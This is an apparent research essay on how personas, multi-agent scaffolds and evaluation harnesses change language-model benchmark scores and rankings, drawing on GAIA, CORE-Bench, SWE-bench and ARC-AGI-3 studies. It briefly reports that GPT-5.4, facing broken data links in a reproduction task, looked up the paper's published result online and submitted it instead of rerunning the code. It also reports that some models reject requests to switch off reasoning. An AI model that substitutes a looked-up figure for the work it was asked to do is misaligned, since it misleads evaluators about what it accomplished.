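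Some of the rise in ratings probably comes from the form of the answers. Hu and colleagues say that the STEM persona adds no facts but steers the model towards a structure that the judge expects. When Ji and colleagues adjusted for answer length on the four Qwen models, the gain fell from 0.97 to 0.36 points for depth and from 0.69 to 0.21 for completeness. About two thirds of the gain was therefore associated with longer answers.

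The choice of judge also affects whether a persona appears to improve correctness. When Ji and colleagues had four models rate the same 200 pairs of answers, all four rated the persona answers higher for depth and completeness. Qwen and Gemini also rated them slightly higher for correctness, but GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 rated them lower. Three people who applied the same checklists to 100 pairs agreed with the main judge about as well as with one another. This supports the judge's use of the checklist but doesn't show whether users would prefer the longer answers.

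Differences between models explain part of the rest. Hu and colleagues tested small models, which may lose more from any distraction. But size can't explain everything, because the gain in depth was nearly the same for Qwen models with 4 billion and 397 billion parameters. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had about as much room to improve as the largest Qwen model, since their plain answers scored about the same for depth. Its developers may have trained it to respond less to roles, but this is a guess.

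In tests by Hu and colleagues, longer persona descriptions lowered MMLU scores more but improved safety more. A paragraph-long expert description, like those ExpertPrompting generates, might therefore suit a request for advice but be a poor choice for an exam question. However, a description's content may matter more than its length. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, where each persona was only 11 to 19 words long, length explained less than 9% of the differences between personas.

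### From a single label to a whole scaffold

These results don't refute multi-persona scaffolds, because in the Wharton test the model makes only one attempt in one context. A scaffold adds more attempts, separate contexts, and steps that criticise and revise the answer. On chess, meta-prompting gained far more than a single expert persona did, even without Python, so the persona label on a single call explains little of that gain.

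Labels could also help inside a scaffold in ways that a single question cannot show. Thinking in terms of a poet and an editor may help the coordinator divide the work. Different titles may add some variety to the replies, and a model called a critic may be more willing to object.

A few experiments have changed the roles within a scaffold. The largest, in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, ran the same debates with and without personas. Averaged over its small models, three very different personas lowered accuracy by 2.7 points on school mathematics, 1.3 on MMLU and 4.4 on common-sense questions. Three nearly identical personas lowered it by 4.3, 4.2 and 7.3 points. Varied personas therefore did slightly better than similar ones, but both did worse than no personas. More capable models lost less accuracy. The personas were deliberately odd, such as a Zen master who speaks in koans, so the experiment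 tests whether different styles of thinking help. It is much weaker evidence about personas with relevant expertise, such as a chess expert on a chess problem.

The early evidence in favour of roles comes from *ChatEval* (2023), a scaffold in which copies of a model discuss which of two answers is better. With different roles, such as a critic and a psychologist, two copies of ChatGPT agreed with human judges on 60.0% of questions. When both had the neutral role "Annotator", they agreed on 53.8%, the same as a single copy. The comparison is well designed, but the test had only 80 questions, so the advantage is five questions, less than one standard error if the scores are independent. The neutral role also made the two copies identical, so even a reliable gain could have come from variety between the copies rather than from the roles themselves.

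Two other role swaps suggest that the persona has little or no effect. In DyLAN, generic assistants did as well as named scientists. In SPP, much of the apparent benefit of specific personas came from runs with generic personas that stopped early.

An ablation would settle whether the persona adds anything if it kept the scaffold and replaced only the names. "Expert Mathematician" would become "Assistant 1", with the same instructions, context, tools and number of calls. In Microsoft's diagnostic panel, Dr. Challenger would become "Participant 3" but would still have to argue against the leading diagnosis. If that instruction were removed along with the name, its effect would be wrongly attributed to the persona.

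Meta-prompting needs two versions of this test because its coordinator invents the roles. In the first, the coordinator plans as usual, and the software deletes the job titles before sending each message. A drop in the score would mean the titles help the experts answer. In the second, the coordinator has only numbered assistants from the start, so a further drop would mean planning with roles helps the coordinator. A third version with shuffled titles, such as a poet for the chess problem, would show whether the titles' meaning matters or only their variety.

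The test would need roughly 10,000 questions per condition to detect a 2-point benefit, by the same calculation that gave 1,600 for a 5-point difference. The average effects in *Principled Personas* are smaller than 2 points.

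## Whether stronger models gain less from scaffolds

Early studies suggested that multi-persona methods need a strong model, since SPP and meta-prompting did much less for GPT-3.5 than for GPT-4. Several later studies suggest instead that strong models no longer need such help. If the later view is right, the elicitation gap should shrink as models improve, and evaluators can worry less about which scaffold they use.

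### A floor for weak models and a shrinking gain for strong ones

Newer evidence still points to a minimum level of ability. *Evolve Together, Fall into Place* (2026) tested teams of agents that learn from experience. On one benchmark, OfficeQA Pro, the weaker of two models scored 2.7 alone and the stronger one 28.5. The best team that mixed them scored 21.5, lower than the stronger model alone.

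Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) present evidence in *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?* that stronger models gain less from scaffolds. They took three multi-agent methods whose inventors had reported large gains with ChatGPT and ran them on the newer Gemini 2.0 Flash. All scores are percentages.

| Method and test | ChatGPT alone | ChatGPT team | Gain | Gemini alone | Gemini team | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
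| MetaGPT on HumanEval (programming) | 67.0 | 87.7 | 20.7 | 90.2 | 93.2 | 3.0 |
| Self-collaboration on MBPP (programming) | 52.2 | 68.2 | 16.0 | 79.6 | 80.8 | 1.2 |
| Debate on GSM8K (school mathematics) | 77 | 85 | 8 | 93.8 | 94.6 | 0.8 |

Gemini had less room to improve, but that doesn't explain the whole drop in gains. The ChatGPT teams removed 33% to 63% of the single model's errors, while the Gemini teams removed 6% to 31%. However, the ChatGPT scores come from the methods' inventors, who may have fitted their prompts to that model.

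A question-by-question comparison in the same study, however, shows that the team's gain can't have changed much. When Gao and colleagues moved from Gemini 1.5 Flash to 2.0 Flash, the single model and the team both solved more questions, but the number that only the team solved stayed about the same, as did the number that only the single model solved. The team's gain is the difference between those two numbers.

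*When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?* (2026) describes smaller gains for stronger models as a consistent finding in recent work. *PublicAgent* (2025) disagrees, citing a data-analysis system whose specialist agents helped the strongest model in 97.5% of comparisons. But a win rate measures how often the agents helped, not how much, so the gain could shrink while the win rate stayed high.

Luck in the single-agent scores can also make a gain seem to shrink, and Yang and Shi work out by how much. If β is the true slope of the gain against the model's ability, a plot against measured single-agent scores will tend to show a slope of

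λβ − (1 − λ),

where λ is the share of the variance in those scores that reflects real differences between models. Suppose the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and the measurement error is 5 points. Then λ = 100 / (100 + 25) = 0.8. A scaffold that helped every model equally (β = 0) would still show a slope of −0.2, so a model that scored 10 points higher would seem to gain 2 points less.

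The choice of baseline can even reverse the trend. Ariel and colleagues measured the gain from step-by-step prompting in 29 open models on GSM8K. For each extra point of baseline accuracy, the gain fell by 0.32 points when the baseline prompt was for a bare answer only, but rose by 0.34 points when the baseline cut the model off before it could reason.

### Several perspectives in one chain of thought

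Just as many models now reason step by step unprompted, a reasoning model may already propose alternatives and criticise its own drafts, so that a scaffold with a critic adds little. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, argue that reasoning models do well partly because they simulate a conversation among different perspectives. (The lead author is not the Kim of the study of agent scaling.)

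One study compared the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B wrote on 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other fields with the output of DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, which share the same base models but lack the reasoning training. Gemini 2.5 Pro counted how often each text contained a self-posed question and its answer, a shift in perspective, a conflict between perspectives or a reconciliation of them.

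After adjustment for the problem and the length of the text, the share of texts with a shift of perspective was 21 points higher for DeepSeek-R1 than for DeepSeek-V3. The difference for QwQ-32B was 38 points. Both differences were larger for questions and answers, at 35 and 46 points. An abstract of *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* on Google's research website attributes over 60% of the reasoning models' accuracy advantage to conversational behaviour. That kind of estimate is correlational, because reasoning training also changes many other things about a model.

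Whether the texts contain several perspectives at all is also debatable. In one task, DeepSeek-R1 had to rewrite the sentence "I flung my hatred into the burning fire". The judge found seven perspectives in its reasoning, including an inventive writer and a checker who objected that "deep-seated" wasn't in the original. A single writer revising a sentence might produce the same text. Kim and colleagues validated the judge on transcripts of human debates with the speakers' names removed, and its estimates of the number of speakers closely tracked the true numbers. This shows that the judge can separate real speakers, but it doesn't establish that the judge would find only one perspective in a text that has only one.

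### Tests of cause and effect

Kim and colleagues tested whether conversational reasoning raises accuracy by changing the internal activity of a smaller model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activity into thousands of features that each tend to respond to a particular kind of text. They chose a feature that responds to expressions of surprise such as "Oh!", mostly in conversation.

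They then strengthened this feature while the model played Countdown, which is similar to the Game of 24. For example, given 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, a player can answer (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Accuracy on 1,024 problems rose from 27.1% to 54.8%. When they suppressed the feature instead, accuracy fell to 23.8%.

The gain is large, but little of it seems to come from conversation in general. Randomly chosen conversational features beat randomly chosen non-conversational ones by only about 4 points. The surprise feature also made the model check its results about six more times per problem, which should help in a game that rewards repeated attempts. In Kim and colleagues' statistical model, checking and similar strategies account for about a fifth of the effect, and the rest is unexplained.

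Their training experiments give better evidence that dialogue itself can help. They first trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown, rewarding only correct answers and the right format. Its accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%, and conversational behaviour became more common. They then trained other copies on correct solutions to the same problems, written as either dialogues or monologues, before starting the reward training. After 40 steps of reward training, the dialogue version scored about 38% and the monologue version 28%. With a Llama model of the same size, the scores after 150 steps were 40% and 18%.

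So dialogue can be a useful format for learning to reason. But none of these experiments tests a reasoning model in a multi-persona scaffold, which would show more directly whether the scaffold has become redundant. Microsoft's diagnosis study comes closer. Its panel of doctor personas helped the reasoning model o3 less than most other models, but helped the newer GPT-5.5 much more.

Developers could also train models to coordinate separate copies of themselves. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* predicts that such training will replace fixed roles for subagents. The system would still have multiple agents, but developers would no longer write their roles by hand.

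### Personas as directions inside the model

In *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*, Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) looked for personas in a model's internal activity instead of its text. They defined eight, including a Planner, an Explorer, a Verifier and an Arbiter who commits to an answer, and represented each as a direction in that activity. To find the Planner's direction, for example, they averaged the model's activity under a prompt such as "Respond like a strategic planner" and subtracted the average under a prompt that discouraged planning. They then measured how closely the activity of four open models followed each direction while the models answered exam questions, and called the combined record a "polylogue".

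The pattern over time looks sensible, with the Interpreter strongest at the start and the Arbiter at the end. The one model without reasoning training showed almost no exploration in its text, much as Kim and colleagues would expect. But the Explorer direction was active in that model too, so reasoning and ordinary models differed less clearly internally than in their texts.

Other results suggest that the directions may not correspond to distinct personas. The eight overlap so much that they amount to only two to four independent directions. They were also not clearly better than eight random directions at predicting whether an answer was correct.

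Herrmann and colleagues then strengthened or weakened selected personas at particular points in the reasoning. Three models gained 0.8, 2.2 and 4.4 points, while Phi-4-reasoning fell from 53.0% to 38.5%. With 504 questions per model, the standard error of each difference is about 3 points if the scores are independent. The loss is much too large to be likely by chance, but the gains could be noise. Herrmann and colleagues say that "polylogue" does not imply separate agents or voices, and their study gives little support to the idea that a reasoning model contains a working team of experts.

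### Three scaffolds on GAIA

Starace tested more directly whether strong models depend less on their scaffold. He registered his predictions before running five models in three scaffolds on GAIA's assistant tasks:

- In ReAct, the baseline, a single agent alternates between reasoning and using tools.
- The planner-actor-rater scaffold gives one model three roles. The planner lists the next steps, the actor carries them out with tools, and the rater accepts the answer or sends it back.
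- In planner-then-executor, the model writes a full plan without tools, and a fresh prompt then asks it to carry out the plan.

The test used 53 questions from Level 1 and 86 from the harder Level 2, with three attempts at each question. This table shows the gap in percentage points between each model's best and worst scaffold. Anthropic's service began returning an error code that its own software couldn't read, which spoiled 314 runs with Anthropic's models. The table therefore gives each gap twice, once with the spoiled runs counted as failures and once with them excluded.

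| Model | Level 1, all runs | Level 1, spoiled runs excluded | Level 2, all runs | Level 2, spoiled runs excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23 | 25 | 20 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7 | 13 | 10 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13 | 3 | 14 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

Starace had predicted smaller gaps between the best and worst scaffolds for the three frontier models, Opus, Gemini and GPT-5.5. That held at Level 1 when the spoiled runs were excluded, and the gap also shrank steadily from Haiku to Sonnet to Opus. At Level 2, Opus had the largest gap. GPT-5.5 had the smallest, at 6 points, but the study's confidence intervals suggest that three equally good scaffolds would show a gap of about 4 points by chance. The GPT-5.5 result is therefore weak evidence of any scaffold effect.

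Only the two scaffolds with planners had spoiled runs, so counting those runs as failures changed Opus's gap in opposite directions at the two levels. At Level 1, ReAct did at least as well as the others, so the failures created a false gap. At Level 2, ReAct did much worse, so the failures hid part of a real gap. Starace treats 28 points as the corrected figure, which assumes that the spoiled runs would have gone about as well as the rest. If they involved harder questions, the true gap lies between 14 and 28 points.

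The Level 2 scores without the spoiled runs help to explain why the prediction failed:

| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% |

Opus did badly with ReAct, so it had a lot of room to improve, and it was capable enough to use either alternative well. Starace suggests that scaffolds may matter more for strong models when the task is hard, or that the easier questions may have left strong models too little room to show a difference.

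Another possible explanation is that the scaffolds had different tools. Only the two scaffolds with planners had the same tools. When those two are compared, Opus's gap at Level 2 falls from 28 points to 1, Sonnet's is 3 or 4, and Haiku's is still 26. So the original prediction looks fairly good for Anthropic's models once the tools are equal. Gemini is the exception among the frontier models, with a gap of 11 points. But both scaffolds separate planning from action, so comparing them can't show how much a strong model gains from that separation over a single agent with the same tools.

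The planner-actor-rater scaffold beat ReAct by 19 to 28 points for Anthropic's models at Level 2, but by only 6 for Gemini and 2 for GPT-5.5. Starace concludes that the model's family matters more than its strength. However, the scaffold's search tool used each provider's own search service where available, so the difference between families could come partly from the search services.

Extra text doesn't explain the gains. At Level 2, ReAct averaged 4,800 tokens per attempt, compared with 3,100 for planner-actor-rater and 2,900 for planner-then-executor. It also made more than twice as many tool calls as either. After a tool error, ReAct reached the right answer 38% of the time, compared with 57% for planner-actor-rater and 51% for planner-then-executor. A rater may catch such errors, or a written plan may help the model recover, but better search results could produce the same difference.

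The experiment also provides little evidence on whether reasoning models already apply the method on their own. Starace had planned to switch reasoning on, but left it unset to control costs and counts it as off for every model. Some models may have reasoned anyway, because some flagship models now reason by default and, as Ariel and colleagues note, reject requests to turn reasoning off. Half of the 30 combinations of model, scaffold and level were also incomplete, all of them with Anthropic's models.

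### What a model's strength predicts

A model's strength partly predicts whether it can use a scaffold at all. On Level 1 of GAIA, a planner-then-executor scaffold cut Haiku's score from 46% to 23%, while Opus scored about 83% with or without it. A weak model may write a poor plan and then follow it. Results on HumanEval and GSM8K suggest that stronger models also gain less on tasks they can nearly solve alone.

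It predicts much less on harder tasks. Sonnet and Opus both scored above the 45% threshold in ReAct at Level 2, yet both gained more than 20 points from the team of roles, though with different tools. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed 18 models on a public leaderboard and found that the same scaffold change on GAIA helped some models and hurt others. They think future models may not need elaborate scaffolds, but consider it more likely that scaffolds will stay important or become more so.

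Even a strong model can fail to use information it already has. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, Rodionov (2026) tested a general coding agent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player must discover. With both models tested, including the stronger one, GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent did worse than one with a scaffold built for those games. The specialised scaffold only organised the work and supplied no extra rules or solutions. When Rodionov had a simple script decide when to restart a game, following the existing instructions, the general agent recovered about 34–60% of the difference.

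Practice on seven separate tutorial mazes lowered GPT-5.5's score on the next maze. It raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score at one of its two reasoning settings and had small, mixed effects at the other. A stronger model may therefore gain more from some kinds of help, even if it needs less of others. Rodionov didn't hold computation fixed, so some of the benefit of the better scaffolds may come from longer runs.

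## How far scores and rankings move when only the scaffold changes

Many of the scaffolds that evaluators use give a single model a command line, a web browser or a file editor, without assigning it expert personas. They differ in details such as how they shorten a long history or respond to a malformed command, and these details can change a score as much as using multiple personas can. Even a large change in scores may not change which model ranks first, because a scaffold may help every model equally. Two scaffolds with the same score may also have solved different tasks.

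### Scores

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified in a deliberately simple scaffold. The model had a command line, a Python shell and a file editor, and could use up to 50 messages and 2 million tokens per task. It solved about 33% of the tasks, compared with 62.2% for the best public scaffold known to use the same model.

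The best scaffolds usually give the model more options or more computation. They often also build in knowledge of the benchmark, for example through separate prompts for isolating a bug, writing tests and retrying. Some of that knowledge would help with any software repair, but some may help only on SWE-bench.

Because of this gap, Pimpale and colleagues made two forecasts for January 2026: 54% with the simple scaffold and 87% with the best ones. For Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, the forecasts were only 11 points apart (55% and 66%), probably because developers had done far less work on scaffolds for it. A small gap on a new benchmark may therefore only mean that nobody has looked hard for a better scaffold.

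The gap can be even wider for a newer model. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, used a corrected version of CORE-Bench Hard, in which an agent has to rerun the code behind a published paper and report a particular result. These are the scores on its 39 tasks:

| Model | Its developer's scaffold (Claude Code or Codex CLI) | OpenCode | CORE-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
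| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.7% | 82.1% | 82.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.3% | 82.1% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.9% | 84.6% | 51.3% |

GPT-5.4 solved 37 tasks in Codex CLI and 20 in CORE-Agent at the same reasoning setting. Some of the other comparisons changed more than the scaffold. Opus 4.5, for example, had its reasoning mode on in OpenCode and off in CORE-Agent.

Part of GPT-5.4's loss came from faults in the setup. In one CORE-Agent task, the links to the data led to a folder that didn't exist. GPT-5.4 searched the web for the paper's published result instead and submitted a figure from the wrong experimental condition. Opus 4.6 found similarly broken links on the same task and scaffold, repaired them and passed. A scaffold defect can therefore be mistaken for a weakness in one model and go unnoticed when another model works around it.

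Letting GPT-5.4 call subagents in Codex CLI made no visible difference to its score. It scored 94.9% without subagents, and 94.9%, 97.4%, 92.3% and 97.4% with limits of one, three, six and nine at a time. These scores are all within one task of the score without subagents, although that score left little room for improvement.

*SWE-Test* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found large gaps between scaffolds on a much harder benchmark. The agent gets the source code of a real program and must write an input that makes the program take a particular branch, a skill that helps find security flaws. With feedback on its attempts, GLM-5.2 solved 41.7% of the 60 tasks in Claude Code and 10.0% in Terminus 2, a general-purpose scaffold. That difference is more than four standard errors if the scores are independent.

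A model doesn't always do best in its own developer's scaffold. In SWE-Test, Qwen3.7-Max solved 13.3% of the tasks in Qwen Coder and 30.0% in Claude Code, while Kimi-K2.6 solved 16.7% in Kimi Code and 35.0% in Claude Code. But Claude models did exceptionally well in Claude Code on the original CORE-Bench Hard, according to Gundlach and colleagues, who speculate that developers gain an advantage by training a model inside the scaffold they sell.

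### Small samples, task choice and answer format

With few tasks, it is hard to tell a scaffold effect from luck. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, ran three models in the four scaffolds that come with τ-bench, an earlier version of the customer service benchmark that Yang and Shi used. They changed only the scaffold setting and ran each combination once on the same 15 retail tasks:

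| Scaffold | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-calling | 73.3% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Few-shot | 73.3% | 53.3% | 60.0% |
| Act | 66.7% | 60.0% | 66.7% |
| ReAct | 53.3% | 46.7% | 40.0% |

GPT-4o's scores differ by up to 26.7 points, or four tasks, across scaffolds. Zhang and colleagues then reran Sonnet with tool-calling without changing anything, and its score rose from 73.3% to 86.7% because it completed two tasks it had failed before.

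That rerun gives a rough idea of how large a gap luck can produce. If two tasks in 15 typically change between runs, each score has a standard deviation of about 6.7 points from rerun noise. Four equally good scaffolds would then show an average gap of about 14 points between the best and the worst. The observed gaps were 20, 20 and 26.7 points, and none was statistically significant on its own. The stronger evidence that the scaffolds differ is that ReAct did worst with all three models. If the four were equally good, the same one would come last all three times in only about one in 16 such experiments.

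The effect of changing the scaffold also depends on the tasks. *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025) extends software repair to several programming languages and tests GPT-4o in adapted versions of three well-known scaffolds. On easy Python tasks, the three scored 55.2%, 25.8% and 38.7%, a range of 29 points. On easy Java tasks, they scored 22.2%, 22.2% and 29.6%, so the scaffold that led by 16 points in Python trailed the third in Java, though probably by only two tasks. On easy Go tasks, the range was less than 3 points.

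A scaffold sometimes changes scores only because it changes the form of the question. Most popular safety benchmarks are multiple-choice, while agents usually work in free text. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that changing the answer format moved safety scores by about 5 to 20 points on otherwise identical questions. Only one of the paper's three scaffolds, map-reduce, reportedly lowered scores, by 7.3 points, and it changed the answer format partway through. Map-reduce splits up an input, has the model process each piece and combines the results, so the answer options may not reach the model intact.

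Once the format is fixed, the scaffold seems to have had little effect on these questions. The differences between models were far larger. In the same scaffold, Claude Opus and Llama 4 were 35.6 points apart on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. This is consistent with the CORE-Bench results, because a scaffold contributes much less when a model has to answer one question than when it has to get someone else's code running.

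### Rankings

A leaderboard usually tests each model in one or two scaffolds, but readers often take it as a ranking of the models themselves. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, asked how far that is justified. They analysed nearly 30,000 attempts from the nine benchmarks of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public collection of agent results. Their measure, inter-scaffold reliability, treats two scaffolds like two examiners who mark the same students and asks whether they would put them in the same order:

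reliability = (M + T/n) / (M + T/n + S + E/n)

Here n is the number of tasks, and the four letters stand for variances:

- M is the variation between models that persists across tasks and scaffolds.
- T is the variation that arises because some models suit some tasks. It counts as agreement, because both scaffolds use the same tasks.
- S is the variation that arises because some models suit some scaffolds.
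- E is everything else, including luck.

A scaffold that helps every model equally doesn't affect the result, because the models' ranking stays the same. With many tasks, the formula is close to M / (M + S), which is 0.5 when the fit between model and scaffold matters as much as the model.

The estimates run from 0.151 (95% interval 0.004 to 0.577) on Online-Mind2Web, a set of web-browsing tasks, to 0.852 (0.631 to 0.947) on CORE-Bench Hard. If the effects follow a normal distribution, as Hardy and colleagues assume, two randomly chosen models keep their order when the scaffold changes in about 55% of cases at 0.151 and 82% at 0.852, compared with 50% by chance. The intervals are wide, partly because each benchmark has only two or three scaffolds. But they don't overlap, so scaffolds seem to change the ranking more on some benchmarks than on others.

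Adding tasks hardly helps when the scaffold is the problem, because more tasks shrink T/n and E/n in the formula but leave S unchanged. A related measure is how reliably a benchmark ranks the underlying models, given the scaffolds it has. On Online-Mind2Web, this reliability would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153 with infinitely many tasks. The same leaderboards rank fixed combinations of model and scaffold with a reliability of 0.935 or higher on every benchmark. A buyer can use them to see which complete system did better, but they are much less informative about which model would do better in another scaffold.

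Gundlach and colleagues compared rankings on the same leaderboard more directly. On GAIA, where Starace also found large gaps between scaffolds, any two models had only about a 58% chance of keeping their order when the scaffold changed. On SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, the order largely held. One pair of scaffolds on CORE-Bench Hard had a negative correlation, which seems at odds with the 0.852, but one of them, Claude Code, ran only Claude models, so the comparison covers a few closely related models whose order can easily change.

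They also found that scaffolds explained more of the variation in accuracy than models did, after adjusting for cost and benchmark. That comparison depends heavily on which models and scaffolds the data include. Hardy and colleagues, who analyzed more models from the same leaderboard, estimated about even odds that accuracy varies more across models than across scaffolds. Cost can differ between scaffolds even more than accuracy does. In the strongest cases, a scaffold designed for one benchmark matched the accuracy of the leaderboard's general-purpose scaffold at about a hundredth of the price.

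*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports that rankings are much more stable than scores when the scaffold changes. It uses results from earlier scaffolds on a subset of tasks to predict full results in a new scaffold. The correlation between predicted and actual rankings stayed above 0.90 even when the R² for scores fell below 0.65.

The range of models probably explains much of the disagreement with Hardy and colleagues. Suppose S is 1 and there are many tasks. With the same scaffolds, a group of similar models with M = 1 has a reliability of 0.5, while a group that includes both very weak and very strong models, with M = 9, has a reliability of 0.9. Combining results from several earlier scaffolds may also average out some of their peculiarities. A ranking can therefore reliably separate strong models from weak ones but provide little evidence about which of two close rivals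 is better.

GPT-5.4's rank among the three models on the corrected CORE-Bench changed with the scaffold. It came last in CORE-Agent, 31 points behind Opus 4.5, and first in OpenCode, by only one task.

Models with similar scores can also change rank when the scaffold stays the same. *UTBoost* (2025) rescored the SWE-bench Lite leaderboard with stricter tests of whether each repair worked. With the SWE-agent scaffold, GPT-4o had led an older version of GPT-4 by 18.33% to 18.00%, or one issue out of 300. After the rescoring, the older model led by one issue.

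At the other extreme, a scaffold can do so much of the work that the models tie. Zhang and colleagues found this on their own benchmark, ComtradeBench, in which an agent downloads trade records from an unreliable service and cleans them. The standard scaffold retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the result itself. Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. On one task, seven models submitted identical data. When the models had to do the scaffold's work themselves, four still submitted perfect data, but GPT-4o did so in only two of five runs and the other two models never did.

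### Which tasks get solved

Hao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCreate*, ran GPT-4o in five leading open-source scaffolds on the 300 issues of SWE-bench Lite. The best scaffold solved 147 issues, and the others each solved between 102 and 119. Together they solved 184, but only 52 were solved by all five. Hao and colleagues conclude that the model could solve the 37 issues that the best scaffold missed but another solved, and that human-designed scaffolds leave a lot of its ability unused.

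The total of 184 overstates what any one scaffold could achieve. Reaching it would require predicting which scaffold will solve each issue, or running all five and identifying the correct repair. The benchmark identifies correct repairs with hidden tests, which a programmer with a new bug doesn't have.

Luck also inflates the total, because five attempts solve more issues than one even if the scaffold never changes. Imagine a single scaffold that always solves 48 of the issues, solves another 140 half the time and never solves the remaining 112. It would average 118 per run, about the same as the five real scaffolds. Over five runs, it would solve

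48 + 140 × 31/32 ≈ 184

issues at least once, and 48 + 140/32 ≈ 52 every time. Those are the same two figures that Hao and colleagues got from five different scaffolds.

The example is probably noisier than real runs. Two of its runs would differ on 23% of issues, whereas the τ-bench rerun differed from the original on 13% of tasks. It also doesn't account for the best scaffold's 147, which is about five standard deviations above 118, so that scaffold was better. But the overlap alone doesn't show that different scaffolds suit different issues. Running the best scaffold five times would show how much of the 184 comes from repeated attempts.

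Hardy and colleagues provide better evidence because they look for tasks that a scaffold makes easier or harder for several models at once. Luck in a single run is unlikely to produce that pattern. They estimate an 84% probability that success on particular tasks varies more with the scaffold than with the model.

The CORE-Bench results are similar. Opus 4.5 solved 32 of the 39 tasks in both CORE-Agent and OpenCode, but the two scaffolds gave different outcomes on 12 tasks. Rerun noise could produce that many differences only if every task had about the same chance of being solved, which is unlikely. Different reasoning settings may also have contributed. If the best scaffold were chosen for each task after seeing the results, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 would both score 100%, but this overstates what is achievable, as the 184 does.

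The transcripts are more direct evidence that the scaffold changed how the models worked. GPT-5.4 read its answer off an image of a figure in 1% of runs in Codex CLI and 56% in CORE-Agent. Opus 4.5 did so in 3% of runs in Claude Code and 62% in CORE-Agent. Agents that read a figure were right 93% of the time when the original code had run cleanly, but only 47% of the time when they had abandoned that code.

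## Whether to test with one standard scaffold or the best available

A scaffold can change both a model's score and its rank among close rivals, so evaluators have to decide whether to test every model with the same simple scaffold or look for the one that works best for each. OpenAI and ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs AI benchmarks, disagreed publicly about this in July 2026 over the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark.

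### The same model at 62.7% and 99.9%

Rodionov compared general and specialised agents on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games in which the player sees a grid, gets no instructions, and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve every game. A model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with human players, so a score of 62.7% doesn't mean it solved 62.7% of the games.

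ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for a model from September 2026 in two setups. The standard setup is a minimal interface that is the same for every provider. The model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep from its earlier thinking. In one game, for example, Astra wrote down the turn number, its coordinates, that it was carrying nothing and that it was facing west. The other setup, the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's own memory features. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the history when it gets long, which OpenAI calls compaction.

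| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Provider Adapter | Gap in points | Cost, standard | Cost, adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38,200 | $21,300 |
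| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The most quoted figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best runs from each setup, and they used different levels of reasoning effort. At equal effort, the gap between the setups ranges from 35.9 points at maximum effort to 80.5 points at low effort. ARC Prize's policy is to run each configuration once, so differences of a point or two within the adapter column mean little, but luck is very unlikely to explain gaps this large at all six effort levels.

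Extra computation doesn't explain them either. The adapter runs cost less at every level, and when both setups solved a game at the same level, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens. Personas play no part, because both setups run a single model with no coordinator or expert roles.

The setups differ in memory. In the standard one, the model can reread its notes but not the reasoning behind its earlier moves. Suzgun and Kalai deliberately hid earlier work from their experts, but a player learning the rules of a game needs to know what it has already worked out. The bottom row suggests that preserving reasoning accounts for only part of the benefit. If a reasoning effort of "none" leaves little hidden reasoning to preserve, most of that 61.5-point gain would have to come from how the adapter handles the rest of the history.

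### Which setup a published score came from

ARC Prize's *Results* page lists one ARC-AGI-3 score per model and doesn't name the setup, although ARC Prize's testing policy promises to label every result. Other sources make it possible to work out the setup for some of the models:

| Model | Score on the results page | Setup | Score in the other setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | Standard | – |
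| Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | Standard | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.95% | Provider Adapter | 62.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% | Probably Provider Adapter | 79% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100.00% | Provider Adapter | 70.3% |

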